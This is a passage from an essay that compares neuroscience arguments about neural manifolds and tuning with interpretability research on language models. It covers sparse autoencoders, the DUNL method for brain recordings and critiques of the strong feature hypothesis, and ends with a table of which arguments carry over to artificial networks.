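Arguments that particular tuning curves matter apply more to hidden units than to the residual stream. Limited connections between neurons in the brain favour tuning that puts the relevant information in a few cells, but in a language model every attention head and hidden unit can read any direction in the residual stream. Firing also uses energy, and nothing comparable in a language model penalises a large activation on one axis more than the same activation spread over several. Training penalties on activations could do this, but only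 if they treated each axis separately.

### Complete access

Neuroscientists could record only a small sample of the relevant cells, and population methods helped partly by giving them a description that didn't depend on which cells the electrodes reached. Safaie and colleagues, for example, could still match activity between monkeys when they included only about 20 neurons.

This argument does not carry over to artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit. They need another reason to prefer a manifold, such as a simpler account of how the network computes its output. They can also check that account against the weights. In the toy circuit where 99 neurons copied neuron 1, reading the connections would show that only neuron 1 drives the output. Researchers can also test more easily whether a population variable is the proportionate cause of an output, because they can change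 the same variable in many different ways.

However, researchers with complete access to a network have to work out which variables to look for. Gurnee and colleagues could read every weight in Claude 3.5 Haiku but still needed dictionary features to find the character-count curve.

### Attractors and forward passes

The best evidence that a neural manifold reflects a mechanism comes from recurrent circuits. A recurrent circuit applies the same connections repeatedly, so it can correct small errors. If each step halves the activity's distance from a ring, about 3 per cent of the original distance remains after five steps. This would explain why head-direction activity stays on its ring during REM sleep, and why activity returned to Vinograd's line attractor after the researchers pushed it away.

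A language model applies each layer once to compute the next token, and each layer normally has its own weights. Later layers might still move a displaced activation back towards a feature manifold, but the architecture does not require it. Researchers could test this by pushing activations off the character-count curve at one layer and measuring their distance from the corresponding curve at each later layer. They would also need to push activations along the curve for comparison, because a layer that shrinks all differences is not correcting errors.

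A forward pass also has no counterpart to sleep, because the input text determines its activations. So researchers can't use a similar test to rule out that a manifold merely reflects the structure of the input.

Language models have a loop outside the forward pass, since each token they produce becomes part of the next input. An attractor could form over many tokens, for example if a model kept returning to the same topic. But this would be a different object from the weekday circle or the character-count curve, which researchers measure within single passes. The argument from attractors carries over most directly to recurrent artificial networks like the one Mante and colleagues trained.

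In what might be a closer counterpart to Sadtler's learning experiment, researchers could train a language model further, rewarding it for activity either within or outside its usual subspace, and compare how quickly it learned each. We can't predict the result from the monkeys' difficulty, because gradient training can adjust every weight at once and a brain probably cannot.

### Sparse dictionaries for brain recordings

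Methods have also moved from artificial networks to brains. Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*, developed DUNL, a type of sparse autoencoder for brain recordings. It addresses mixed selectivity within a single neuron. A dopamine neuron, for example, responds to both how noticeable and how valuable an event is, and the two responses overlap in time.

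DUNL models a neuron's expected activity μ as

μ = g(a + h₁ ∗ x₁ + h₂ ∗ x₂ + …)

Here, a is the baseline activity, and g converts the total into a firing rate. Each kernel hₖ is the shape of one kind of response, and xₖ lists when that response occurred and how strong it was, with zeros at all other times. The symbol ∗ means that a copy of the kernel starts at each nonzero entry and is multiplied by that entry. If a kernel is (1, 2, 1) and the list has a 3 at the fifth time step, the copy adds 3, 6 and 3 at steps five, six and seven. The method learns the kernels from the data and penalises lists with many nonzero entries.

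Ba (2025), one of DUNL's developers, reports in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that the method separated dopamine neurons' responses into components for salience and value. This is some evidence that a mixed response can consist of simpler parts, as defenders of sparse features would expect. But people still have to label the components, and Ba asks whether these components are the true ones.

How much DUNL discovers also depends on the information researchers supply. *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* supplied the times of the odour pulses and used DUNL to learn a single kernel for each neuron, so the method had to estimate only the shape and strength of the responses, not which events mattered. A sparse autoencoder for a language model is normally trained without such information. It also divides a population's activity into directions, while DUNL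 divides one neuron's activity into responses over time, so DUNL's success is only indirect evidence for sparse autoencoders.

Klindt and colleagues looked for directions across populations. They grouped similar patterns of activity with K-means, a clustering method, and treated the centre of each group as a direction. They then measured the similarity of the images that most activated each direction. In recordings from 449 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques viewing 1,379 images, the directions were easier to interpret than single sites. Some corresponded to faces, round objects or keyboard keys.

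Klindt and colleagues also analysed 159 neurons from a face-selective area. An earlier study of these neurons had concluded that individual cells represented separate, interpretable properties of faces. Klindt and colleagues found that directions combining several cells represented such properties even better. This suggests that some clearly tuned cells may only approximate a cleaner population direction.

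In brain scans of eight people, the directions also matched better than single units, between people and between sessions. Part of this advantage could come from averaging. If a unit's response is half signal and half independent noise, its correlation between two sessions is 0.5. The average of ten such units with the same signal would have a correlation of 0.91, whether or not the brain uses that average.

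These results support directions over units, but not sparse dictionaries in particular. In an image-classifying network, K-means directions were more interpretable than those from a sparse autoencoder. K-means directions were also more interpretable than single units in untrained networks, so their advantage over units does not depend on the network having learned useful features.

### The case against the strong feature hypothesis

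Some interpretability researchers have looked for a complete catalogue of a network's features. That goal assumes that the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is true and that each direction has one meaning people can understand on its own. Together these assumptions form the strong feature hypothesis. It resembles Barlow's neuron doctrine, with directions in place of high-level neurons.

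Critics within the field accept that networks represent many things as directions, but doubt that this is a complete account. One objection is that there is no fixed list of simple concepts in the world. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, six directions are enough to describe it, but a larger dictionary might learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one direction for every activation in its training data. It would then reconstruct those activations perfectly without explaining anything about how the network represents concepts.

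A second objection is that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter may not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A network could contain similar variables. Researchers who label features only by the inputs that activate them might miss these variables or give them misleading names.

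The most far-reaching objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if it behaves in the right way without having such a part. The chess program AlphaZero may rank one move above another because of a long search through possible games. The ranking must appear somewhere in the program before it acts, but there may be no internal variable for the reasons behind it. A complete list of features would then leave out what the program represents tacitly.

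The best reply to the first objection is that mathematics can sometimes single out one set of features. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, assume that data come from underlying variables **z**, such as which objects are in a picture. If a network learns to classify the data well, and its activations **y** preserve the variables, then under certain conditions the relation between them is linear:

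**y** = A**z**

For example, one image network's activation for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball was close to the sum of its activations for pictures of each alone.

Even if there are more variables than dimensions, it may be possible to recover **z** from **y**. This works if at most K variables are nonzero at once and any 2K columns of A are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If two such lists **z** and **z′** gave the same activation, then A(**z** − **z′**) would be zero. But **z** − **z′** has at most 2K nonzero entries, so independence makes them all zero, and the two lists must be the same. With three colours and three shapes, the right dictionary could then depend on the facts and not just on how many directions a researcher allows.

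This proof takes A as known, and learning A from activations requires further conditions. The proof also shows that the reply fails when many features share a small subspace. In Gerasimov's artificial data, 20 features lay in one plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so one active feature could be replaced by a combination of two others, and different autoencoders used different combinations. The same problem arises when many dictionary features each cover part of a curve that spans only a few dimensions. The reply is therefore strongest for sparse features without this problem, and weakest for the quantities that most interest advocates of manifolds.

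The theory also assumes a list of underlying variables, which is partly what the critics dispute. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is controversial, but argue that the theory also works if the variables are just ones that can be extracted from the data. The theory does not answer the objection about tacit representation, because it concerns variables behind the data and not every rule or procedure a network follows. The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis survives all three objections and is enough for many uses of sparse autoencoders.

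### How the arguments transfer

The table includes two arguments from earlier sections that depend only on mathematics, so they apply to any set of activations that meets their conditions.

| Argument | What it showed in brains | Does it transfer? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units have mixed selectivity | Many neurons have no single meaning | Yes, against units but not against directions | Directions must separate the variables better than units do |
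| Population structure is stable | Similar activity recurs across days and animals after linear alignment | Partly, in favour of subspaces but not of curvature | Researchers must compare separately trained networks, not only retrained autoencoders |
| PCA overestimates dimension | A population that encodes few variables can occupy many linear dimensions | Yes | The activations must lie on a curved manifold |
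| Simple tasks and smooth signals produce low-dimensional shapes | Some arcs and loops need no special mechanism | Yes | Researchers must vary few things, average heavily or analyse smoothly changing activations |
| Manifolds persist without matching input | Connections keep head-direction activity on a ring during REM sleep | Not to a single forward pass | The network must be recurrent, or its later layers must correct displaced activations |
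| Animals struggle to leave a manifold | Monkeys learned new patterns outside it only over several days | Unknown | Further training must be slower outside the subspace than within it |
| A small sample reveals the population's state | About 20 neurons were enough to match activity between monkeys | No, because researchers can record every unit | It would matter only if they lacked full access |
| Particular tuning curves matter | Cells have their own nonlinearities, limited connections and energy costs | To hidden units, but much less to the residual stream | The architecture or training must treat individual axes differently |
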